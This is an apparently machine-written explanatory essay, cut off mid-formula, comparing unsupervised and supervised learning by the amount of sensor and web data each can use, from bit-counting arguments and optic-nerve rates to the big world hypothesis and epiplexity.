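# Can unsupervised learning make better use of the world's sensor and web data than supervised training?

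## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. Most current systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. The two main families of methods differ in where they get the right answers needed to count those errors. In supervised learning, a person or a trusted procedure supplies an answer for every example, whereas in unsupervised learning the examples come without answers.

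Unsupervised learning is attractive because it can use unannotated data, and cameras, microphones, scientific instruments and the web produce far more data than people could ever annotate. People have long disagreed about whether a model trained on this data ends up better than one trained on a smaller set of annotated examples. The disagreement persists partly because they mean different things by "unsupervised" and "better".

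### One photograph, five ways to learn from it

Take a photograph from somebody's holiday page: a brown dog running along a beach, with the caption "Bruno finally meets the sea".

An annotator looks at a picture and picks "dog" from a fixed list. That choice is a label, and supervised learning trains a network to reproduce it from the pixels.

Weakly supervised learning replaces the annotator's answer with the caption, which already exists and is free. The caption is a poor label because it never uses the word "dog", and nothing in the image corresponds to "finally". But with hundreds of millions of such pairs, enough captions mention what is in the picture for a model to learn from them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on an image model from Meta, traces the approach to a 2016 network that predicted all the words of the caption. It describes CLIP, a 2021 model that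 learns representations of images and captions together, as a much stronger descendant.

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Suppose annotators have labelled a thousand animal photographs, and Bruno's photograph is among a million unlabelled ones. A network trained on the thousand classifies Bruno as a dog with high confidence, and a second, larger network then trains on that guess as if a person had made it. Such a guess is usually called a pseudo-label. The term "semi-supervised" has changed meaning, which can confuse readers of older work. An article in Communications of the ACM used it for any method that trains first on unlabelled data and then on a smaller labelled set. Most researchers would now call that method self-supervised or unsupervised pretraining.

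Any training that uses the photograph's pixels without its caption is unsupervised. A program might group the photograph with similar pictures, or learn to store it in less space. Graves and Ranzato (2018), in the conference tutorial *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, call the undefined task the basic challenge of the field. Without a label to specify what the network has to get right, the engineer must decide.

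Self-supervised learning is the most common way of making the choice. For example, a researcher can black out the square that contains Bruno's head and train the network to fill it in from the legs, the tail and the sand. The procedure is the same as in supervised learning, with an input, a target and an error to reduce, except that the target, here the missing pixels, comes from the example itself.

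Training a network to fill in missing parts of a picture, such as a dog's head, is useful because the network learns to turn each image into a representation, a list of often a thousand or so numbers that makes other tasks easier to solve. The first, large training run is called pretraining, and the later training on a task somebody cares about is called adaptation. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka uses the example of a classifier for bird species. One can pretrain the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on unlabelled pictures with a filling-in task, and in both cases then train it on a small labelled set of birds.

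The two standard methods for that second step are fine-tuning and linear probing. Fine-tuning continues to adjust the pretrained network's weights, now on the bird photographs. A linear probe freezes those weights and trains one layer on top, which computes a weighted sum of the representation for each species and picks the species with the largest sum. The probe is the stricter test of pretraining, because such a simple layer can separate the species only if the representation already nearly separates them. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but it can improve a mediocre representation, so a good score is weaker evidence that the pretraining worked well.

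Both steps use labels, so "learning without labels" nearly always means pretraining without labels. A fair comparison with supervised training therefore changes only the first step.

### The case from counting bits

The original argument for unlabelled data compares the number of bits in a label with the number in the data it describes. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out in *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, that a label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits on average. For 1,000 categories that is just under 10 bits, so ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the list, are always enough to find the right one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored at one byte per pixel for each of three colours, takes up 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, about 120,000 times as many as its label.

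Graves and Ranzato calculated how much information the labels and images of a whole dataset contain. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, so its labels total roughly 12.8 million bits. The images, even shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, total about 500 billion bits. Graves and Ranzato also noted that a network with around 30 million weights can memorise randomly shuffled ImageNet labels, which means it can score perfectly in training while learning nothing about the world. The same network could not memorise random pixels, because at 32 bits per weight it holds about one billion bits, a five-hundredth of what it would need. It can predict pixels well only by finding regularities in them.

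Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, in *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, called the shortage of labels the "label poverty problem" and proposed solving it either by working very hard to get lots of labels or by learning features from unlabelled data.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, had long made a version of this argument about people. According to *Unsupervised Learning*, a set of NYU lecture slides, he observed in 1996 that a child learning to see mostly just looks. Every so often its mother says "that's a dog", but this provides one bit of information per second at best. The visual system has about 10¹⁴ connections (synapses), and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds (a rounded figure, equal to some 32 years). Setting 10¹⁴ connections in that time takes 10⁵ bits per second, and there is "only one place you can get that much information: from the input itself". Hinton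 repeated the point in 2014 while answering questions from the public on Reddit. *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016) records that version, in which the figure is 10⁵ "dimensions of constraint per second" and the input includes the body's sense of its own position.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made the same point with a well-known comparison at the 2016 NIPS conference, the main annual meeting on neural networks. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) gives his wording as "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning." Supervised learning was the icing, and the cherry was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from occasional rewards. The portions reflect how much the machine must predict under each method. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) put the reward at a few bits for some trials, human-supplied answers at 10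 to 10,000 bits per trial, and unsupervised prediction, such as predicting the next frames of a video, at millions of bits. In 2019 he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" but kept the portions the same. Researchers in reinforcement learning responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Their technical argument was that one can construct many reward signals from a single experience, for example by treating whatever happened as if it had been the goal.

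Hinton's calculation assumes that each connection needs about one bit of evidence to determine its weight, but AlexNet, one of the best-known networks of the 2010s, learned from much less. This image classifier had 60 million weights and was trained on about 12.8 million bits of labels, or about a fifth of a bit per weight. According to the 2012 paper on AlexNet, a page of which is reproduced in the NYU slides, 10 bits per image were too few to avoid considerable overfitting, that is, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. To reduce overfitting, random crops and mirror images were used to multiply the training set by 2,048, and a method called dropout added noise inside the network. Hinton thought noise might also help the brain cope with having thousands of times more parameters than experiences. A shortage of label bits is therefore a real handicap, but it does not by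 itself rule out learning from labels.

The other weakness is in the figure of millions of bits. The size of an image file measures storage, and most of what it stores is repetition or accident. Neighboring pixels of sky are nearly the same blue, and the exact position of each grain of sand is useless. LeCun added a warning under his own figure in 2017, "But these are unreliable bits!" Graves and Ranzato raise a deeper objection, which I think is fatal to the naive version of the argument for models that learn by assigning probabilities to pixels. Telling such a model which ImageNet class to draw changes its pictures enormously, but improves its score by at most about 10 bits per image, out of hundreds of thousands. Training therefore rewards the network very little for recognizing that there is a dog in the picture, and much more for getting the texture of the sand right. The high ratio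 of pixel bits to label bits, which makes labels look like a poor source of information, also makes the useful information in the pixels hard to find.

The case for unlabelled data is therefore weaker than the cake analogy suggests, though it still has merit. Bengio and colleagues accept that pretraining may extract all sorts of structure irrelevant to the final task. They regard this as harmless where computing is cheap and labels are expensive, as long as the resulting representation makes the task easier. We cannot determine how much of a data stream is learnable structure and how much is noise by counting its raw bits.

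### From 2006 to the language models

Unsupervised learning came first in the modern revival of neural networks. Around 2006 deep networks, those with many layers, were very hard to train, and Hinton's group found a method that worked, which Hinton describes in *How to do backpropagation in a brain*. The first layer of features learns to reconstruct the pixels, the second learns to reconstruct the first layer's outputs, and so on upwards. Labels are added only after this, to fine-tune the whole stack. The method beat standard training on handwritten digits in 2006 and set a record on a benchmark of spoken sentences in 2009, and by 2012 a descendant of the speech system was running voice search on Android phones. In the same year AlexNet almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition using labels alone, thanks to more than a million images collected and labelled by Fei-Fei Li and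 her collaborators. Meanwhile, a simpler type of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit, had made it possible to train deep networks without first training each layer separately. Interest in unsupervised learning fell away. When LeCun gave the cake lecture in 2016, its abstract, NIPS's *Predictive Learning*, acknowledged that almost all working systems relied on labels that people had curated.

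The reversal came from work on text. Word2vec, a 2013 method from Google, had already learned to represent words as useful lists of numbers from unlabelled writing. In 2018 OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT pretrained whole networks by predicting words, then fine-tuned them for particular tasks. By 2021 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the systems that had revolutionised language processing were all pretrained this way. Progress on pictures and video was slower. In *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, LeCun (2019) rated filling in the blanks as working "great" for language and "so-so" for images. LeCun (2025) still held that generative prediction, in which a model produces the missing data itself, works only for text and other discrete data. Video is harder because no one can list every possible next second of it, whereas a network can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary.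 Image researchers made progress largely with other training objectives. By 2025, according to Siméoni and colleagues, self-supervised models had reached the same plateau in linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet as models trained in other ways.

It may seem odd to count language models as learning without labels when people wrote every word they train on. Raschka's example shows why researchers do. Take the sentence "It is beautiful and sunny outside", hide the word "sunny", and train a network to restore it. Whoever wrote the sentence was describing the weather, and nobody went through it afterwards attaching answers. The hidden word is a part of the data that serves as the target for another part, which is the definition of self-supervised learning. By the same test Bruno's caption can fall on either side. Predicting "sea" from "Bruno finally meets the" is self-supervised, and predicting the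 caption from the photograph is weakly supervised. (The later stages of building a chatbot, in which people write model answers or grade the machine's, do use human supervision.)

Writers choose what is worth mentioning, so text is already condensed into roughly the categories people care about. A camera records a dog and the sand around it with the same fidelity. The success of text prediction is therefore strong evidence that training without labels can work at enormous scale, but much weaker evidence that it can do so on sensor data, where no author has chosen what to include.

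### Four meanings of "better"

Suppose a hospital has 500 scans that radiologists have annotated and 500,000 that nobody has, and it wants the most accurate classifier it can build with those 500 labels. Here "better" means more accurate at a fixed number of labels. This comparison favours unlabelled data almost by design, because the hospital can ignore the extra scans if they don't help. The result also depends heavily on which supervised network is used for comparison. With 500 labels, a network that starts from random weights is easy to beat, but one already pretrained on ImageNet's million labels is much harder. Whether the ImageNet labels should count towards the 500 depends on what one wants to know.

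A company with a budget rather than a fixed set of scans will compare methods by their accuracy at a given total cost. If a label costs five cents, a million labels cost $50,000, which would also buy a good deal of processor time for training on unlabelled images. Unlabelled data need no annotation, but someone still has to collect, store and filter them and pay for the computing. A method that needs far fewer labels can therefore cost more overall, though it can also cost less, particularly where labelling takes a specialist's time.

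Laboratories that build the largest models care more about the ceiling, meaning the accuracy each approach reaches when data and computing no longer limit it. Label-based training has also grown very large. Siméoni and colleagues mention a proprietary set of 300 million labelled images and a weakly supervised model trained on 86 billion image-and-text samples. When every method levels off at about the same score on ImageNet, the methods may be equally good, or the test may no longer be able to distinguish them.

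Finally, "better use" can mean that one pretrained model serves a wider range of tasks. Graves and Ranzato argued that training a network for one task does not push it to represent anything the task does not require. It can recognise objects without learning the laws of physics, whereas a model trained to predict its observations benefits from any law that improves its predictions. A comparison on a single kind of task can miss this advantage. Siméoni and colleagues found that their self-supervised model, DINOv3, with its weights frozen, performed about as well as the descendants of CLIP at tasks that concern a whole image, such as naming its main object, but clearly better at tasks that need an answer for each part of the image, such as outlining every object or estimating distances. That difference would matter to someone building a robot but not to someone who only wanted to sort holiday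 photographs.

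## Counting the data the world offers

The amount of data a set of sensors produces is the number of sensors multiplied by the data rate of each and by the time they run. The best-known calculation of this kind compares the data a small child takes in with the data used to train a large language model. LeCun has presented it many times, with changing numbers, as a reason to train on video and other sensor data as well as text.

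### A four-year-old and a language model

At the computer-vision conference ECCV in September 2026, LeCun said that a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, the word-pieces it splits text into. Leiphone's edited Chinese transcript of the talk, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), gives the size of a token as two to three bytes. At three bytes each, the tokens total 9 × 10¹³ bytes, or roughly 10¹⁴, which would take one person about 400,000 years to read.

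The child's total depends on the optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain and have about a million fibres each. If each fibre carries one byte per second, two eyes deliver two megabytes per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds, and so has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun made the same comparison at a business conference in Paris, saying that by the age of four, a child has taken in about as much data through vision alone as all the text on the internet contains.

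The Leiphone transcript gives the waking time as 60,000 hours, which is impossible because four years contain only 35,000 hours. LeCun probably said "sixteen thousand", or eleven waking hours a day. With 60,000 hours, the child's total would be over 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and the two totals would no longer match.

In 2024 the same comparison favoured the child much more heavily. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* compares 10¹³ tokens of text at two bytes each with 16,000 hours of visual input at 20 megabytes per second, which is about 10¹⁵ bytes, or fifty times as much data. LeCun has since raised his figure for text fivefold and cut his figure for the optic nerve's data rate tenfold, so the two totals are now about equal. He still concludes that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, and he has left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds models based on this view.

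Fridman objected in the interview that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of visual data. LeCun answered that the physical environment is much richer than anything people can express in language. Counting bytes cannot settle their disagreement, but it can show whether the supply of data is large, as long as the estimated data rate is roughly right.

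### Checking the rate of the optic nerve

Physiological estimates support the lower rate. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) studied the retina's ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. According to Live Science, the researchers calculated that the 100,000 ganglion cells in a guinea pig's retina send about 875,000 bits per second. That is about 8.75 bits, or 1.1 bytes, per cell per second, almost exactly what LeCun now assumes. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so the researchers estimated that it sends roughly 10 million bits per second. Two eyes would send about 2.5 megabytes per second.

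The figure varies with the type of cell, the animal and what the animal is looking at. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, cites averages of 21 and 13 bits per second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, but only about 2 to 3 bits per second for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. All are far below the 80 bits per second per fibre that LeCun's 2024 figure implies. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checked the interview, also gives about 2 megabytes per second instead of 20.

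*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) is about the gap between how much the senses take in and how little people do with it. According to Discover Magazine's summary of its numbers for the eye, a neuron fires at most about 50 times a second and each pulse carries 2 bits, which makes 100 bits per second. If all two million fibres did this all the time, they would carry 25 megabytes (200 million bits) per second, so this figure is closer to a ceiling. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's own background activity, gives much lower figures of a million bits per second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex.

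The estimate depends even more on where one counts than on the rate of a fibre. The light receptors at the back of one eye produce about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the retina discards or condenses most of this before anything enters the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person's behaviour, such as typing or speaking, carries only about 10 bits per second. The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 waking hours.

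| Where the count takes place | Bits per second | Total by age four, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Light receptors, both eyes (Discover Magazine) | 3.2 billion | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Optic nerves, every fibre at its maximum (Discover Magazine) | 200 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs (Live Science) | 20 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Leaving the retina, low estimate (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7 × 10¹² |
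| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7 × 10⁷ |

Counting data at the wrong stage of the visual system can greatly inflate an estimate. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, another forum post, counted at the receptors and estimated that a 30-year-old has received 153 petabytes (1.5 × 10¹⁷ bytes) of visual data. Readers replied that the optic nerves carry only 1 to 10 million bits per second. The post's author then recalculated using the top of that range, excluding time asleep, and got 0.78 petabytes, about 200 times less.

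LeCun's comparison takes vision from the middle of the table and text from near the bottom, since people produce text. A camera's raw pixels belong near the top. The match at 10¹⁴ bytes therefore depends partly on where LeCun chose to count, and a different choice could put either side ahead by a factor of a hundred or more. Under any reasonable choice, though, one pair of eyes takes in enough data over a few years to be worth comparing with a language model's whole training set, and there are several billion pairs of eyes and many cameras.

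### How much text, image and video there is

LeCun describes the 30 trillion tokens as all the public text on the internet, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates that there is much more. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first estimated the size of Google's index. They looked up 100 words of known frequency, noted how many results Google reported for each, and inferred a total of about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and four bytes make a token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each factor, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

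At four bytes per token, the web's text comes to 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, about eighteen times what the four-year-old has seen. The child has seen about as much data as a language model's training set contains.

However, most web text is unsuitable for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They also treated training on the same text several times as equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. Their summary of the revised paper (Villalobos et al., 2024) put the resulting "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

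That period has now begun. The forecast depends on how fast training sets grow, and Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, gives a rate of 2.7 times per year. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so on that trend the largest sets of 2026 would hold about 110 trillion. LeCun's figure of 30 trillion is well below this, but the gap is weak evidence of a slowdown, because his is a round number for a typical model and developers of some of the largest models do not publish the size of their training sets. Epoch expects human-written data to grow more slowly, because developers are spending more of their computing on training models to reason. For that stage, DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens of practice material. Epoch still thinks training runs could exhaust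 public text before 2030.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there are 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video. These are single estimates with no uncertainty range, and they rest on the strong assumption that an image or a second of video corresponds to about 30 tokens of text. The underlying amounts are therefore 10 trillion images and 45 trillion seconds, or 12.5 billion hours, of video.

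The result depends heavily on the conversion. The world's online video is 2.6 times as large as the text of the indexed web when measured in tokens, but about 45,000 times as large when measured in bytes at LeCun's two megabytes per second. Thirty tokens is also few for an image. Many image models cut a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 16-by-16 squares, which makes 196 tokens, and a video model may need several frames per second. Villalobos and colleagues' conclusion that images and video could not prevent a shortage of training data follows only if 30 is about right. The later Epoch report says that nobody knows how to equate these kinds of data with text, and suggests that they might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. It adds that they would have to improve valuable abilities by a comparable amount, which experiments would have to test.

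### What anyone could store or train on

A web archive contains only what somebody chose to record and upload. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that people and machines created, captured or copied 33 billion terabytes of data in a year, or 3.3 × 10²² bytes. Recording everything that passes through the optic nerves of eight billion people, at two megabytes per second for sixteen hours a day, would produce 3.4 × 10²³ bytes a year, ten times as much. Scientific instruments add to the total. Villalobos and colleagues also quote a forecast that genome sequencing alone would produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. The low end of that range is 20,000 times the size of a language model's training text.

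Nobody could keep all of this, so anyone who trains on sensor data has to take a sample, usually a very small one. A million hours of video, for example, would fill 7.2 petabytes at two megabytes per second. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* says that 15,000 hours of video equal 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube. This is a speaker's round number, not an official statistic, but it implies 500 hours of new video every minute, or 263 million hours in a year. At that rate, a million hours would be about 33 hours' worth of uploads, or 0.4% of a year's total.

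The same rate gives a rough check on Epoch's estimate of the stock of online video. At 263 million hours a year, uploading 12.5 billion hours to YouTube would take nearly 48 years, and YouTube has existed only since 2005. Either most online video is hosted outside YouTube or the estimate is too high, though an error of a factor of two or three would make little difference here.

Training on the whole stock would be expensive but no longer absurd. A standard approximation is that training takes six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. For a model with a trillion parameters, one pass over the video stock would cost

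6 × 10¹² × 1.35 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²⁷ operations.

Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, two of the largest models announced in 2023, so the video run would take about 160 times as much computing as either. According to Epoch's later report, the computing used for the largest runs has grown four to five times a year. If that continued for the three years after Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the largest runs would now use between 3 × 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁷ operations, and the video run would need only about 1.3 to 2.5 times as many. This is an extrapolation, since companies rarely publish the figure. The comparison also assumes 30 tokens per second of video. With 196 tokens for a single frame each second, the video run would take 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

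A trillion-parameter model would also be too small for this much data. Language models usually need about 20 training tokens per parameter, so by this rule a model of that size needs only 20 trillion tokens, or 1.5% of the video stock. A model large enough to use all of it would have 67.5 trillion parameters and take more than 5 × 10²⁹ operations to train. The rule may not hold for video, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Even so, computing power and model size limit training on video, rather than the shortage of data that increasingly limits training on text.

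Having a lot of recordings does not guarantee a capable model, either. In the ECCV talk, LeCun mentioned that carmakers and others have billions of hours of driving data, including the actions of expert drivers, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

### A world bigger than the model

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the mismatch in size between the world and the model is permanent. They call this the big world hypothesis. According to a description of a 2023 talk by Javed, from the Canadian research institute Amii, the world is for many problems several orders of magnitude larger than the agent (the system that learns and acts), and the agent could not represent the best way of behaving even with infinite data.

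In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that the internet is finite and made the stronger claim that the world is "massively bigger than everything we've stored on the internet". One reason is that the world contains other agents, each as complicated as the one trying to learn about them, so any agent must rely on severe approximations. Sutton proposes fitting the approximation to the part of the world where the agent currently is, and changing it as the agent moves on. A model whose weights stay fixed after training cannot do this, however large its training set.

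Javed also argued that there are too few experts to work out what training data every task needs. Before people could prepare data to teach a drone to navigate by echo, like a bat, experts would have to work out what good data looked like. The drone's own microphones would supply the data without their help. The argument applies to labels as much as to the artificial data Javed was criticising. It does not support pretraining on a fixed collection of video, though, because Sutton and Javed want an agent that acts, pursues goals and learns from the results.

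In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis mathematically. Earlier work imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computing, whereas they place the agent inside its world, as a program that the world itself runs. Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. This grid can simulate any computer, so it can also simulate a learning agent in a finite patch of cells. The patch limits the agent's capacity, and the grid around it is always larger.

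They then define a goal, which they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest one that does so when given y. An agent's interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because a very short program can describe its future with or without its past. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score well, an agent must behave in a way that is complicated but predictable from its experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its best possible score. Since nobody can compute K in general, they also define a practical version of the score based on prediction errors, and prove that an agent trying to maximise this version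 does worse if it stops learning.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) had proposed two similar properties for any artificial test of the hypothesis: extra capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of a given size should never stop learning. But the second property comes almost directly from how Lewandowski and colleagues define the practical score, which is the error of a frozen predictor minus the error of one that keeps learning. An agent that freezes its predictor scores zero by definition. The theorem shows that the hypothesis is coherent and that one can build a test for it, but not that recognising dogs, or driving, is a problem of this kind.

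The experiment tests learning methods in a world reduced to the agent's own actions. Networks built only from linear layers sustained their interactivity, and deeper ones reached much higher levels. Networks with the usual nonlinear units collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. Since practical models are nearly all nonlinear, the result suggests that endless learning is hard for current methods even with unlimited data.

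The opposing view is that a big world may still allow a small solution. The Game of Life, for example, has an infinite grid, but a few lines of code state its rule completely. An agent could learn that rule from a modest number of examples, though it would never have enough capacity to forecast the entire grid. Whether it is better to model the rule or the whole grid depends on the task. A network that sorts holiday photographs can ignore nearly everything in them, and a fixed set of examples may well be enough to train it. Zheng and Meister measure 10 bits per second in human behaviour, which also suggests that people need to act on only a tiny part of what they sense. But they also ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to handle so little.

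Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed, raised a version of this objection when she said that many newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust the result for real roads. A simulator written by engineers is much smaller than the real world, so its success would suggest that driving needs only a small part of that world. Javed replied that engineers had to keep repairing the simulator each time driving on real roads revealed a mistake, and that the agent should make these repairs itself. Sutton added that something unexpected will happen anyway when the car drives on real roads.

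## Estimating how much of a data stream can be learned

Whether a small model can represent a big world depends on how much there is to learn from recordings of that world. The size of a recording is a poor guide to how much can be learned from it. Suppose we have three one-gigabyte files: television static, with every pixel random; footage of an empty room from a fixed camera, under constant light; and about 330,000 pages of text.

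Nobody can compress the static, because no pixel helps predict the next. The footage of the room shrinks to a single frame, perhaps 150 kilobytes, and an instruction to repeat it. A real camera would add its own static, which would take up far more space than the frame. The best language models can compress the text to less than a tenth of its size. A model learns nothing reusable from the static, and almost nothing from the room after the first frame. From the text, it can learn spelling, grammar and a good deal about whatever the pages describe.

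### Entropy and predictive information

The standard correction to a byte count is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record data when one knows its probabilities. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits, because a good code can describe long runs of heads very briefly. Static with 256 equally likely brightness values has 8 bits per pixel, the maximum. The empty room has almost none, and text lies in between. Entropy is low for repetitive data, but choosing training data with the highest entropy would still favor static, which has no patterns to learn.

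Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, proposed counting only the part of a record that helps to predict what comes next. Let H(T) be the entropy of a record with T observations. The predictive information is the number of bits that knowing the past saves in describing the future:

I = H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together).

For a long record, H(T) is the sum of a part that grows in proportion to T and a remainder that grows more slowly. The proportional part cancels in the subtraction, so only the remainder helps with prediction. The useful fraction of the data therefore shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer.

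How fast the remainder grows depends on the source. Bialek and colleagues simulated chains of a billion binary values, called spins, in which neighbouring spins influenced each other. When the strength of this influence was fixed, the remainder stayed constant, because only the last spin helps to predict the next one. When the strength changed randomly every 400,000 spins, the remainder grew as the logarithm of the length, because a longer stretch gives a better estimate of the current strength. When distant spins also influenced each other, the remainder grew as a power of the length, because longer stretches reveal ever weaker influences. The total entropy grew almost linearly in all three cases, so these differences were not visible in it.

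The logarithmic case covers any source that follows a known kind of rule with K unknown parameters. (K is simply a count here, not the program length of the previous section.) The error in an estimate of a parameter typically shrinks as 1/√T, and writing the parameter down to that precision takes about ½ log₂ T bits. For all the parameters together, the predictive information is roughly

I ≈ (K/2) log₂ T.

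With K = 1,000, a million observations yield about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, and a trillion yield about 20,000. Doubling the data adds 500 bits regardless of the record's length. A vibration sensor on a machine described by a few constants may be a source of this kind. If so, another year of readings would add almost nothing to what a model could learn.

Power-law growth occurs when no finite list of parameters describes the source. Bialek and colleagues thought this case was more relevant to many real tasks, which have too many parameters for the logarithmic formula to apply in practice. They also saw hints that language shows power-law growth.

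They also showed that the predictive information is the area under a learning curve. The curve plots how many more bits a learner needs to encode the next observation, given everything seen so far, than someone with perfect knowledge of the source would need. Predictive information can therefore be measured, but the theory assumes the best possible predictor, with unlimited computing power. Given an encrypted film, for example, such a predictor could find the key and see the film, whereas no realistic learner could distinguish the file from random noise.

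### Structure for a learner with limited computing

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure that includes this limit. Imagine sending a dataset X to someone in two parts: a program P that assigns probabilities to data, and then the data themselves, in a code based on those probabilities. A longer program may predict better and so shorten the second part. Among all programs that run within a given time, one chooses the program that minimises the total length,

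|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, the part of the information that the learner can extract as reusable structure. The length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy, which the learner has to treat as random.

Static needs only a very short program that gives all values the same probability, so its epiplexity is close to zero and its time-bounded entropy is at the maximum. The empty room also needs only a short program, but almost no unpredictable detail remains. Text needs a long program and still leaves a lot of unpredictable detail. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) describes white noise as hard to learn and trivial repetition as easy, but both as low in epiplexity.

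The encrypted film now also counts as noise. Finzi and colleagues prove a version of this for cryptographic pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a long sequence. By the ordinary definition, the sequence has no more entropy than the key. But for any learner whose running time grows only as a power of the sequence's length, nearly every bit is random, and the epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

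In an experiment with cellular automata, epiplexity varied greatly between sources that look almost equally simple. Each automaton is a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained networks to predict the final row from the starting one. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, and the networks learned it almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30, so its data had high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The networks' loss on it kept falling slowly as computing increased, and it had by far the highest epiplexity of the three.

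### From a loss curve to a number

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into the weights. Suppose two computers start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a batch of data with its network and sends it, using a number of bits equal to the network's loss on that batch. Both computers then train on the batch, so their networks stay identical. They repeat this for each batch. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained network, and the total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve.

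If the sender had used the trained network from the start, the data alone would have taken as many bits as the final loss multiplied by the number of tokens. Subtracting this leaves the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, which is the estimate of epiplexity. If the loss fell in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area would be a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. For static the curve never falls, and for the empty room it falls at once and stays flat, so both areas are small. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the same area as a signal for choosing training data.

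The subtraction is a heuristic, because both code lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible code, and the difference between two upper limits is not necessarily an upper limit. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a more rigorous method, in which a student network trains on data generated by a teacher network, and the code length added at each step depends on how much the two networks' predictions differ. This typically takes two to ten times as long as the area method. The area method usually gives a result several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets in much the same order.

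For large datasets, one can calculate the area from a scaling law. Suppose the model is so large that only the amount of data limits it, and its loss after D tokens is

L(D) = E + (D₀/D)ᵇ.

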